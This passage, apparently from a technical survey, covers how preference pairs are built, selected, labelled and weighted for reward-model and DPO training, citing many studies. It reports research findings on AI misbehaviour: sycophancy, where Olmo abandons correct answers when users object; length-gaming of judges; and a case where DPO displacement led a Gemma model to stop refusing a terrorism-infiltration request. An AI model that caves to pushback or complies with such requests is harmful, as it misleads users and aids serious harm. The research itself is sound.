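Wang and colleagues repeated the training with Auto-J, a separate judge model. With the larger version of Auto-J, their method reached a win rate of 35.40%, against 28.94% for ordinary self-rewarding, so the benefit doesn't depend on self-judging. However, in the second round of that run, the win rate rose by four points while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%. Much of what the model learned in that round seems to have been to write longer answers.

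### What an easy comparison teaches

Suppose the current policy always gets the arithmetic right in a tax question but often omits an exemption, and the initial model gets both wrong. A comparison between the two models has a clear winner, but part of the training signal is for arithmetic, which the policy already gets right. A comparison between two of the policy's responses, only one of which mentions the exemption, is harder to judge, but its training signal is for the error the policy still makes.

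In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues found that making the rejected response worse helped little. They used a large reward model to sort responses into five levels of quality. When the best response was always the chosen one, replacing the second-best response with the worst as the rejected one raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 33.6 to 36.5. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. In another test that kept the chosen responses the same, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. *AIR* (2025) also found that training on pairs scored 9 and 7 improved a model more than training on pairs scored 3 and 1.

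These results seem to contradict the table above, where worse rejected responses brought most of the gain. This may be because Pan and colleagues had a strong judge, which could order even fairly close responses correctly. In self-rewarding, a narrow gap probably leads to more wrong labels, so old responses may help mainly by making the labels more accurate.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give more weight to the gap in quality between the two responses in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although neither small model was clearly better than the 8-billion-parameter model. Across 21 such pairings, results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled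 off. A developer therefore needs enough contrast to get most labels right, but gains little from widening the gap further.

Easy comparisons also don't test whether a reward model can rank the best responses, where its mistakes matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how errors in a reward affect the policy trained on it. In their model, if β is 0.1 and rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth before training, and fewer than 1% from the bottom half. A reward model can train a nearly optimal policy even if it orders only the top responses correctly, but reversing their order ruins the policy.

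However, Zhang and colleagues measure quality by rank. If the top tenth of responses are almost equally good, misordering them changes many ranks but loses little real quality. Their result is a reason to look for important differences among the best responses, but it doesn't justify trying to settle every near-tie.

### The cost of using two fixed models

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, found that the models in its pool were all so good that their responses no longer differed enough. The team deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses. They also added 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one.

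DPO learns any consistent difference between the two models, including ones nobody wanted to reward. In one experiment by Geng and colleagues, the chosen responses had three bold headings and the rejected ones had two. After training on these pairs, a model that had averaged 5.9 headings produced 81.

The side effects can be hard to see in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. No example showed the behaviour openly, and removing up to 60,000 suspect examples barely lowered the rate. The large Qwen model abandons correct answers about 22 times as often as the tiny one, and training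 passed on this difference along with the difference in quality.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show how easily style can reveal which response was chosen. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, someone who looks only at bullet points can identify the chosen response 70% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. Training a small Olmo model on pairs from many models raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training it on pairs from the same two models lowered the average by 0.14. Drawing responses from more models helped most of the models they trained, even without a judge.

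Other failures have different causes. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), training on similar Qwen pairs at first made a model less accurate. The developers fixed this by turning off a mechanism that spreads work among parts of the network. The same data had not harmed a model without that mechanism.

Temporal Self-Rewarding may have a milder form of the same problem, since many rejected responses come from one old model. Answers from Llama 3.1 8B became 56% longer during training, so length probably helped predict which response was chosen. A developer who uses old responses should draw them from several checkpoints and let judges decide each pair, so that an old response sometimes wins. Including some of the policy's current responses also helps. When Pan and colleagues made these 10% of a high-quality dataset, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4.

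### The best and worst of many samples

A developer can also widen the gap without another model by sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst. At a spread of 0.1, two random responses are 0.36 logits apart on average. The best and worst of four are 0.65 apart, and the best and worst of 16 are 1.12 apart, so the better one wins 75% of the time.

A reward model usually selects the best and worst responses. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the expected quality gap between the two responses selected from 16 falls from 1.12 to 0.56 logits. The two responses then differ three times as much in the reward model's errors as in quality. People can correct some of those errors if they label the selected pairs, but if the reward model also assigns the labels, the policy learns the errors.

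Very large samples don't help much. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew up to 200 responses per prompt and found that with large samples, pairing the best with the worst stopped helping or made the policy worse. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean gave results about three points better than rejecting the very worst, perhaps because the worst is too easy to recognise. They advise rejecting the worst of five responses and choosing the best of as many as is practical. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version, which pairs the best and worst of four responses and drops pairs where one is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

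### Anchor scripts

Exam boards also compare new work with old work, but they do it either to link scales, using anchor scripts, or to check markers. Walland and Benton describe "seeding", in which a board slips scripts that senior examiners have already marked into a marker's ordinary work.

Comparing two close essays with an anchor essay measures the gap between them less precisely than comparing them directly. A hundred direct comparisons between two tied essays measure the gap with a standard error of 0.2 logits. If judges instead compare each essay 50 times with an anchor of the same quality, the standard error is 0.4, and reaching the same precision as direct comparison takes four times as many judgements. If the anchor is so weak that it loses nine times in ten, it takes eleven times as many judgements as direct comparison.

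A response from the initial model is usually a weak anchor. Beating it shows that the policy has improved, but comparing two current responses with it is an inefficient way to find out which is better. Old responses are good for tracking progress. If the policy's win rate against them stays at 73% for several rounds, the policy has stopped improving relative to them, even if its reward is still rising.

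### Harder prompts

Some exams have a harder paper for stronger students, because easy questions would give most of them nearly full marks. Prompts with a right answer can likewise be matched to the policy's ability. If a policy answers correctly 95% of the time, exactly one response is correct in 9.5% of pairs. That share rises to 32% at a success rate of 80% and to 50% at a success rate of 50%. Prompts can also be too hard, since the share falls back to 9.5% when the policy succeeds only 5% of the time. A developer can estimate the success rate on each prompt from about eight responses and keep the prompts that the policy sometimes fails.

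When a request has no right answer, the developer can add requirements to it. If a response meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, the share of pairs in which one response meets more requirements than the other rises from 18% with one requirement to 69% with ten.

Few real users make ten demands at once, so training on prompts that do may improve skills users rarely need. Harder prompts also tend to need longer answers, whose flaws judges may miss. In Meta's Llama 2 data, near-ties became more common despite harder prompts.

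Exam boards face another difficulty when they change the task. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), from England's exams regulator, reviews earlier evidence that examiners don't fully allow for a harder exam and so judge the students who took it too harshly. Model developers avoid this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

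### Detailed criteria or an overall judgement

Exam boards in England have tried to make essay marking more consistent by writing detailed mark schemes. Walland and Benton report that this hasn't worked as well as hoped, and that such schemes can narrow teaching to whatever earns marks. Comparative judgement (CJ) replaces the criteria with an overall judgement. Levels-only marking, in which examiners choose a level but not an exact mark, is a compromise between the two. Examiners find choosing exact marks slow and difficult, and earlier Cambridge research found that dropping them loses little information.

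Reward modelling has recently moved the other way. A language model checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. Good responses often meet the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues break these ties by giving GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring responses and asking it to add a criterion that separates them, then repeating this with the new rubric. In one medical example, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

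The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 40.3% of pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B, a fairly strong small model. After four refinements with strong responses, the rubrics agreed on 49.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because ties counted as disagreements. If the original rubrics tied on 20% of pairs, breaking those ties at random would have raised agreement to 50.3%.

Better training results are stronger evidence that the new criteria weren't random. Training with rubrics refined on varied strong responses raised a model's win rate on health questions from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these wins, so the model may partly have learned to produce the responses GPT-4.1 favors. But its score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

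The two fields have moved in opposite directions for practical reasons. An exam board pays people to apply its mark scheme, and every extra distinction takes them time. A developer can have a language model write a rubric for each prompt and apply it to millions of responses. An overall judgement can also reward a quality that nobody thought to list in a rubric.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by having GPT-4.1 compare responses to find new criteria. A developer could do the same with human experts, asking them to compare close pairs and explain their choices, then turning recurring reasons into criteria. Other experts should then check the criteria on new pairs, because people can always find some difference between two responses, whether or not it matters.

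### Helping judges see the difference

When judges are torn between a clearer response and a more accurate one, the developer can ask about each quality separately. Suppose A is 0.8 logits ahead in clarity, B is 0.8 logits ahead in accuracy, and judges value both equally. Judges split evenly when asked which is better overall, but they choose A 69% of the time when asked only about clarity and B 69% of the time when asked only about accuracy. About 73 judgements per question would establish both differences. The developer must then decide how much each quality counts, a decision that an overall judgement would have left to the judges.

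If judges miss a difference, they may need help from experts or tools. A program can run the code in each response, check citations or highlight where two proofs diverge. Under Xing's model of attention, a tool that raises the share of the gap judges notice from one fifth to three fifths makes each label on a close pair nine times as informative.

But judges may trust a tool too much. If it misses an error in a proof, they may stop looking and all make the same mistake. The developer can check for this using the exam boards' seeding method. Some pairs contain a known flaw that the tool reports, some contain one that it misses, and in others it reports a flaw that isn't there. Only half the judges see the tool's report. The tool is worth using if it helps judges find real flaws without making them overlook the ones it misses or accept its false alarms.

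### When to stop

The decision to stop should depend on how much better labels could still improve the policy. Suppose the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. Their quality follows a bell curve with a small standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with it. On random pairs from the current policy, the reward model agrees with a new label with a probability of about ½ + 0.28ρσ. The response it picks from the 16 is better than a random one by about 1.77ρσ. Dividing 1.77 by 0.28 gives

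$$\text{possible improvement in logits} \approx 6.3 \times (\text{highest possible accuracy} - \text{current accuracy})$$

One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth about 0.06 logits, whatever the spread.

In round 10 of the earlier example, judges agreed on 52.3% of pairs, which gives a V of 0.0115. The accuracy limit in that example's table, 61%, holds for any distribution of gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the limit is ½ + 0.8√V, or 58.6%. The reward model's accuracy was 57%, so perfect labels could add at most 1.6 points, or 0.10 logits. Judges would then prefer the improved responses about 52.5% of the time. Some of this gain may be a preference for length, so the developer should repeat the calculation with pairs of equal length.

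The same formula gives the value of one more batch. The developer trains the reward model with and without the latest batch and compares the two versions on the holdout. If 10,000 labels raised accuracy from 56.7% to 57.0%, they were worth about 0.02 logits, and the next batch will probably be worth less. A developer who won't pay for an improvement smaller than 0.05 logits should stop collecting labels. Changes this small are hard to measure from one batch, so the trend over several batches is a better guide. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of pairs, 5,000 holdout labels give a standard error of about 0.6 points on the difference in accuracy.

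Accuracy must be measured on random pairs of current responses, because a reward model that is right 95% of the time when comparing the policy with its initial version may still be unable to choose between two current responses. Before stopping, the developer can run a trial batch with harder prompts or better-equipped judges and repeat the calculation. If the possible improvement is much larger, the rest of the money is better spent on those prompts or judges.

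An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If one response in 1,000 gives dangerous advice, a holdout of 500 pairs will contain about one example, too few to affect the decision to stop. The developer should keep searching for such responses separately, even after ordinary collection ends.

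## Selecting and weighting pairs for training

A developer can generate far more pairs than judges can label, and so must choose which ones to send them. The developer must then decide which labeled pairs to train on and how much weight to give each. One group of researchers recommends training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, but another recommends those with the largest.

### What makes a pair worth labelling

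As described earlier, the information a label gives a reward model about a feature is p(1−p) times the squared difference between the responses in that feature. The best pairs to label are therefore closely matched in quality but different in content.

In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton compare eight rules for choosing pairs. One picks the pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50%, another picks the widest predicted gaps, and others use Fisher information. Three invented pairs show how these rules differ:

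| Pair | Better response wins | Difference in features | Closest-first rule | Widest-gap rule | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 50% | 0.1 | Joint first | Joint last | 0.0025 |
| One clearer, one more accurate | 50% | 1 | Joint first | Joint last | 0.25 |
| One plainly better | 90% | 1 | Last | First | 0.09 |

The closest-first rule can't tell near-copies from the most informative pair.

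With many features, Fisher information is a matrix, and the developer needs a way to compare batches. A *D-optimal* design is the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant, which is roughly the product of the information about each feature. Suppose each of 100 pairs differs in either clarity or accuracy. If all 100 differ in clarity, the product is 100 × 0 = 0. A 90–10 split gives 900 and an even split gives 2,500, so a D-optimal design spreads labels across features.

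Shen, Sun and Ton applied this to the features in a reward model's last layer. Across two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, D-optimal selection and a version that also takes earlier labels into account performed best and most consistently. Comparing responses to different prompts made the labels even more useful, though a judge may struggle to compare responses as different as a tax answer and a poem.

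### Choosing pairs for the final policy

A precise reward model isn't the final goal, since some of its errors hardly change what the policy writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for the policy itself. They prove that, after DPO on n labels, the policy falls short of the best possible one by about

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

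Here C is a constant, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each feature, and Σ† is its inverse. The matrix I measures how much the best policy's responses vary in each feature. An error in a feature's weight does more harm if those responses vary a lot in that feature.

Suppose the best policy's responses have a variance of 9 in how well they check arithmetic and 1 in tone, and each pair differs by one unit in only one of these features. If a share s of the labels goes to arithmetic pairs, the criterion is 9/s + 1/(1−s). An even split gives 20. Putting three quarters of the labels on arithmetic pairs gives 16, the lowest value, so the developer can get an equally good policy with 20% fewer labels than an even split would need.

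The criterion contains no p(1−p), so it doesn't favour close pairs. It can't be used to find them before the first round of DPO, because every DPO gap is still zero. The theory also assumes that the responses to each prompt differ enough. Han and colleagues point out that if a pool contains only near-duplicates, the policy can't learn some things from it, however many comparisons judges make.

The ideal design depends on the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so the researchers use the reference model instead. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, the resulting design reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with Dope, a design for learning rankings. It reduced the shortfall by 58% to 61% compared with ActiveDPO, but ActiveDPO is meant to choose pairs over many rounds and had only one in this simulation.

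In another simulation, the reference model produced a few responses far more often than the rest. Choosing responses in proportion to how often the model produced them did worst, because most of the labels went to the common responses. Ordinary sampling from a policy that mostly produces a few answers could waste labels in the same way.

Han and colleagues also trained real models. They trained GPT-2-large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews, choosing either 175 of 1,000 prompts or one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both ways of choosing gave a better trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model than arbitrary pairs did. They then chose 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses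 to the dataset's own more often than it did after training on arbitrary pairs. The paper shows these gains in plots, and both models are small.

### Changing how the policy samples

A developer can also change how the policy generates pairs, rather than choosing among existing ones. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) generates half the pairs in the ordinary way. For the other half, it samples one response from a version of the policy that exaggerates what training has changed, and one from a version that partly undoes those changes. Both versions adjust the policy's logits, the scores it computes for every possible next token. With β at 0.1, the first version uses 1.1 times the policy's logits minus 0.1 times the reference model's, and the second uses 0.9 times the policy's plus 0.1 times the reference model's.

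PILAF resembles pairing current responses with old ones, but both responses stay close to the current policy. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, and the number of labels is unchanged. In the first round, PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling because the policy and the reference model are identical.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, collecting new labels either in large rounds or at every step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the drift.

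| Labelling | Sampling | Reward | Drift from reference model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In rounds | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| In rounds | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| At every step | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| At every step | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

In the first setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels. Most of its advantage came from drifting less. The reward rose by 0.36 logits in one setting, which is equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons, and by only 0.08 in the other, or 52%. A reward model supplied all the labels, following the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the test had no inattentive judges or shared biases.

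### Why random pairs are hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in DPO with freshly sampled responses. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest DPO gaps. The experiments used several AI judges and models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection didn't consistently raise win rates, and each active-selection cycle took about 20 times as long as a cycle with random pairs.

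Active selection made one fragile model, Gemma-2B, more stable. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with one of the judges, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy rose by 0.06 points. The differences between random and active selection were much smaller for two stronger base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

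Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and it favours wide gaps, so their result doesn't rule out Fisher-information designs. But those designs may also gain little when responses differ in many ways. Among the 28 pairs that eight responses form, the most different pair carries on average about 4.4 times as much information as a random one if only one feature matters. If 1,000 independent features matter equally, all 28 pairs differ by similar amounts overall, and the most different carries only about 9% more information than a random one.

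Selection can also make biases worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns that an AI judge's errors may balance out over ordinary pairs but not over the selected ones. Suppose a judge favours longer answers by 0.3 logits on coding prompts and shorter ones by 0.3 on requests for advice. With equal numbers of each, the reward model learns no overall preference for length. If selection makes 80% of the pairs coding pairs, the model learns to prefer longer answers by about 0.18 logits.

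### Small gaps or large gaps

Once a developer has labels, choosing which ones to train on takes little effort. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the pairs with the smallest gap in DPO implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, arguing that these pairs are the hardest and produce the largest training updates. They kept 10% of each of four datasets, then trained a small Gemma reward model and, separately, a Llama policy with DPO. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, and the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, both in percent.

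| Dataset | Reward model: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Pairs with the smallest gaps beat random pairs every time, though by only about one point in the DPO tests. For reward models, Qi and colleagues report that these pairs beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their table shows this in 11 of 20. The method also did worse than random pairs on reasoning questions in three of the four datasets.

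Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached the opposite conclusion on HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on all the labels and used it to measure the reward gap in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps, used it to train a policy, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The last row uses DPO instead and measures the gaps with a DPO model.

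| Policy | All pairs | Random pairs | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept, largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

These results are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from several shares, for both random pairs and pairs with large gaps. The reward models trained on filtered pairs were more confident than those trained on random pairs, but hardly more accurate. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

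### Which gap each study measured

The type of gap doesn't explain the conflict between the two results, even though Qi and colleagues might seem to have measured the model's current preferences and Lin and colleagues true quality. The policy in training starts with a DPO gap of zero on every pair, so Qi and colleagues took their gaps from a different model that had already been through DPO. Lin and colleagues also used DPO gaps in one test and still did better with large ones.

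The sign of the gap may explain more of it. Lin and colleagues ignored the sign, so their smallest gaps were near-ties. Qi and colleagues kept it, so a gap of −3, where the selecting model strongly prefers the rejected response, ranks as smaller than a gap of 0. If the selecting model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the chosen 10% are all pairs where it prefers the rejected response, and only those where the preference is slight are near-ties.

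Automated scoring produced the labels in three of the four datasets, so a disagreement could expose a mistake that the selecting model makes consistently. This fits the large improvement with Skywork on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for random pairs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the method also beat random selection on human labels, including HH-RLHF.

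The difference between a model's current gap and the true gap still matters. If a judge's label follows the Bradley–Terry formula, its average push on the model's gap is the true chance of winning minus the chance that the model currently predicts:

| True gap | Model's current gap | Average push | Keep small current gaps? | Keep large true gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 logits (75%) | 0 (50%) | +0.25 | Yes | Yes |
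| 0.2 logits (55%) | 0 (50%) | +0.05 | Yes | No |
| 1.1 logits (75%) | 1.1 logits (75%) | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 logits (55%) | 1.1 logits (75%) | −0.20 | No | No |

Both rules keep the pair in the top row, which teaches the model most, but each also keeps a pair that teaches it little or nothing. Both discard the pair in the last row, which would correct the model's overconfidence.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two rules by subtracting the size of the policy's current gap from that of a reward model's gap. They measure the current gap using the likelihood the policy assigns to each response, averaged over its tokens, so it does not start at zero as DPO gaps do. Training on the 40% of pairs with the largest difference beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval for a Llama model and 6.2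 for a Gemma model. It also beat selecting pairs by either gap alone.

Huang and colleagues' measure still discards the pair in the last row. They accept this because their labels come from a reward model, which always gives the same winner for that pair. DPO then only widens the gap, so training on the pair couldn't correct overconfidence, though it could with human labels.

### Removing labels that look wrong

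In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the gap between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The average favoured the rejected response in about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers then compared the labels in a validation set with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of labels where the models most strongly favoured the chosen response, 54.4% where the average gap was near zero, and 16.4% where the models most strongly favoured the rejected response.

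New reward models trained only on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next fifth were right about half the time. The researchers propose reversing labels that look wrong and softening ambiguous ones.

Sorting pairs by whether a model agrees with the label distorts the data even if every label is sound. Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a true gap of 1.1 logits. Judges will choose the better response about 750 times and the worse one about 250 times. A reward model trained only on those 250 labels learns the reverse of what judges prefer. If the developer drops or reverses them, every label favors the better response, and no finite gap fits the data.

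Relabelling only the 250 doesn't solve the problem either. About 188 labels would change, raising the win rate to 94% and the estimated gap to 2.7 logits. A developer should therefore filter on the size of the gap without looking at which candidate won, as Lin and colleagues did. To find careless labels, the developer can have experts check a random sample that includes labels that match the model's predictions.

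### Near-duplicates and likelihood displacement

Near-copies waste labels when a developer trains a reward model, but in DPO they can do harm. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much training has changed the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 1, multiplying this difference by β = 0.1 gives 0.2 logits. The result and the loss are the same if the chosen one's falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3, but the chosen response is then only 37% as likely as before. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

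It can happen when the two responses are similar because changing the weights to make one less likely also makes the other less likely. Write *a* for the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, *b* for the rejected one's, and *c* for their overlap (the dot product). After one small DPO step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to *a* − *c*, and the rejected one's in proportion to *c* − *b*. Here are two invented cases:

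| Responses | a | b | c | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.80 | −1.30 | +2.10 |
| Near-copies | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 | +0.20 |

DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses whether or not they are near-copies, but when they are, it makes both less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found this kind of spillover between similar responses in an experiment, where one training step that made a preferred response more likely also made a paraphrase more likely.

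The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either response in the pair. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an example from Noam Razin and colleagues, who studied displacement in a small Gemma model. The model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO shifted probability away from refusals, and the model then complied. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs this score flagged worked better than adding a training term to keep the preferred responses likely.

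Since then, researchers have tried changing the training method instead of the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimisation problem inside another to control how probabilities shift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and replaces its usual penalty for drift with others that resist this effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* looks for small changes to the weights that make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. Removing near-copies is still a simple precaution with any of these methods, and if the developer removes them before labelling, judges don't have to read them.

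A reward model doesn't generate text, so this kind of displacement can't affect it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin removed pairs with an embedding similarity of 0.8 or more and compared the remaining pairs with a random sample of the same size. The filtering made little difference for models with at least a billion parameters, but it often helped a model with 350 million.

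### Discarding, down-weighting and soft labels

Suppose response A has a 55% chance of beating response B, so the true gap is 0.20 logits, and one judge has chosen A. With an ordinary loss, training keeps widening the gap for as long as it continues, because no finite gap fits a single win. The developer can instead discard the pair, reduce its weight, or use a soft label, which replaces the win with a probability:

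$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here d is the gap, σ is the logistic function and q is the soft label. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so a soft label of 0.55 moves the gap towards 0.20 logits, whether the gap starts above or below that value.

The table compares these options when the model can adjust this pair's gap freely, starting from zero. The second column shows the gap once an ordinary label has pushed it to 2.2 logits. The last column shows the result when thousands of similar pairs share one weight, so the 45% of labels that favour the worse response also count.

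| Treatment | Gap it drives towards, one pair | Gap after the same training | Gap from thousands of similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | No limit | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary label at a tenth of the weight | No limit | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Every win softened to 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Soft label of 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Discarded | Depends on other data | 0 | Depends on other data |

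Reducing a label's weight slows training on it but doesn't change the gap between A and B that training moves toward. In DPO with β at 0.1, a gap of 2.2 logits requires making A about 3.6 billion times as likely relative to B as it was before training, while a gap of 0.20 requires making it about seven times as likely. Ordinary labels on near-ties are therefore riskiest when DPO makes many passes over a small dataset and can memorise individual pairs.

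A reward model that sees thousands of similar pairs once each has less need for soft labels, because if one side wins 55% of those comparisons, ordinary win/loss labels already average out to 55%. Labeling every win 0.9 instead of 1 makes that average less accurate, since it shrinks large score gaps as well as small ones. A tie-aware loss can also keep the score gap small for near-ties, but it requires judges to report ties. The margin Meta required between scores when training Llama 2's reward models had no effect on near-ties, because it was zero for the closest pairs.

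Soft labels also require an estimate of the probability, and a few votes estimate it poorly. If ten judges compare A and B, there is a 37% chance that the split will be at least 7–3 in either direction. A 7–3 split gives a soft label of 0.7 and a gap of 0.85 logits, four times the true gap. That is still safer than an ordinary label, which puts no limit on the gap. A developer could use a reward model's prediction as the soft label instead, but this would train the policy on the reward model's errors.

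Random labelling errors also shrink the measured gap between candidates. If 30% of labels flip, a 75% preference becomes 60%, and each label on a close pair carries only about a sixth as much information. Giving such labels less weight makes sense when the developer mixes a noisy batch with cleaner ones.

Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped labels in four datasets and concluded that reward models can tolerate up to 30% to 40% wrong labels, although their predictions move towards 50%. That limit is too high for some models. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama 2 7B kept only 79% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was 70%, it fell to about 55%, not far above chance.

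### Choosing a treatment

To use the table below, a developer needs an estimate of each pair's gap that doesn't depend on the pair's own label. One way is to split the data in half, train a reward model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. Anchor pairs show whether judges make more errors than the gaps alone would cause. The thresholds are rough, and the developer should compare any filter with a random subset of the same size on the randomly paired holdout.

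| Estimated gap, ignoring sign | Judges as accurate on anchors as expected | Judges less accurate than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, but the texts are near-copies | Discard | Discard |
| Below 0.2 logits, different texts | Reward model: keep ordinary labels and avoid repeated passes. DPO: use vote shares from several judges, or discard | Reward model: keep only if the batch improves accuracy on the holdout. DPO: discard |
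| 0.2 to 1.1 logits | Keep at full weight | Reduce the weight relative to cleaner batches |
| Above 1.1 logits, current model sees little difference | Keep at full weight, and have experts check a random sample | Have experts check a random sample before training, since the estimate itself may be wrong |
| Above 1.1 logits, current model predicts a similar gap | Keep a random share to save training time | Keep a random share, at reduced weight |
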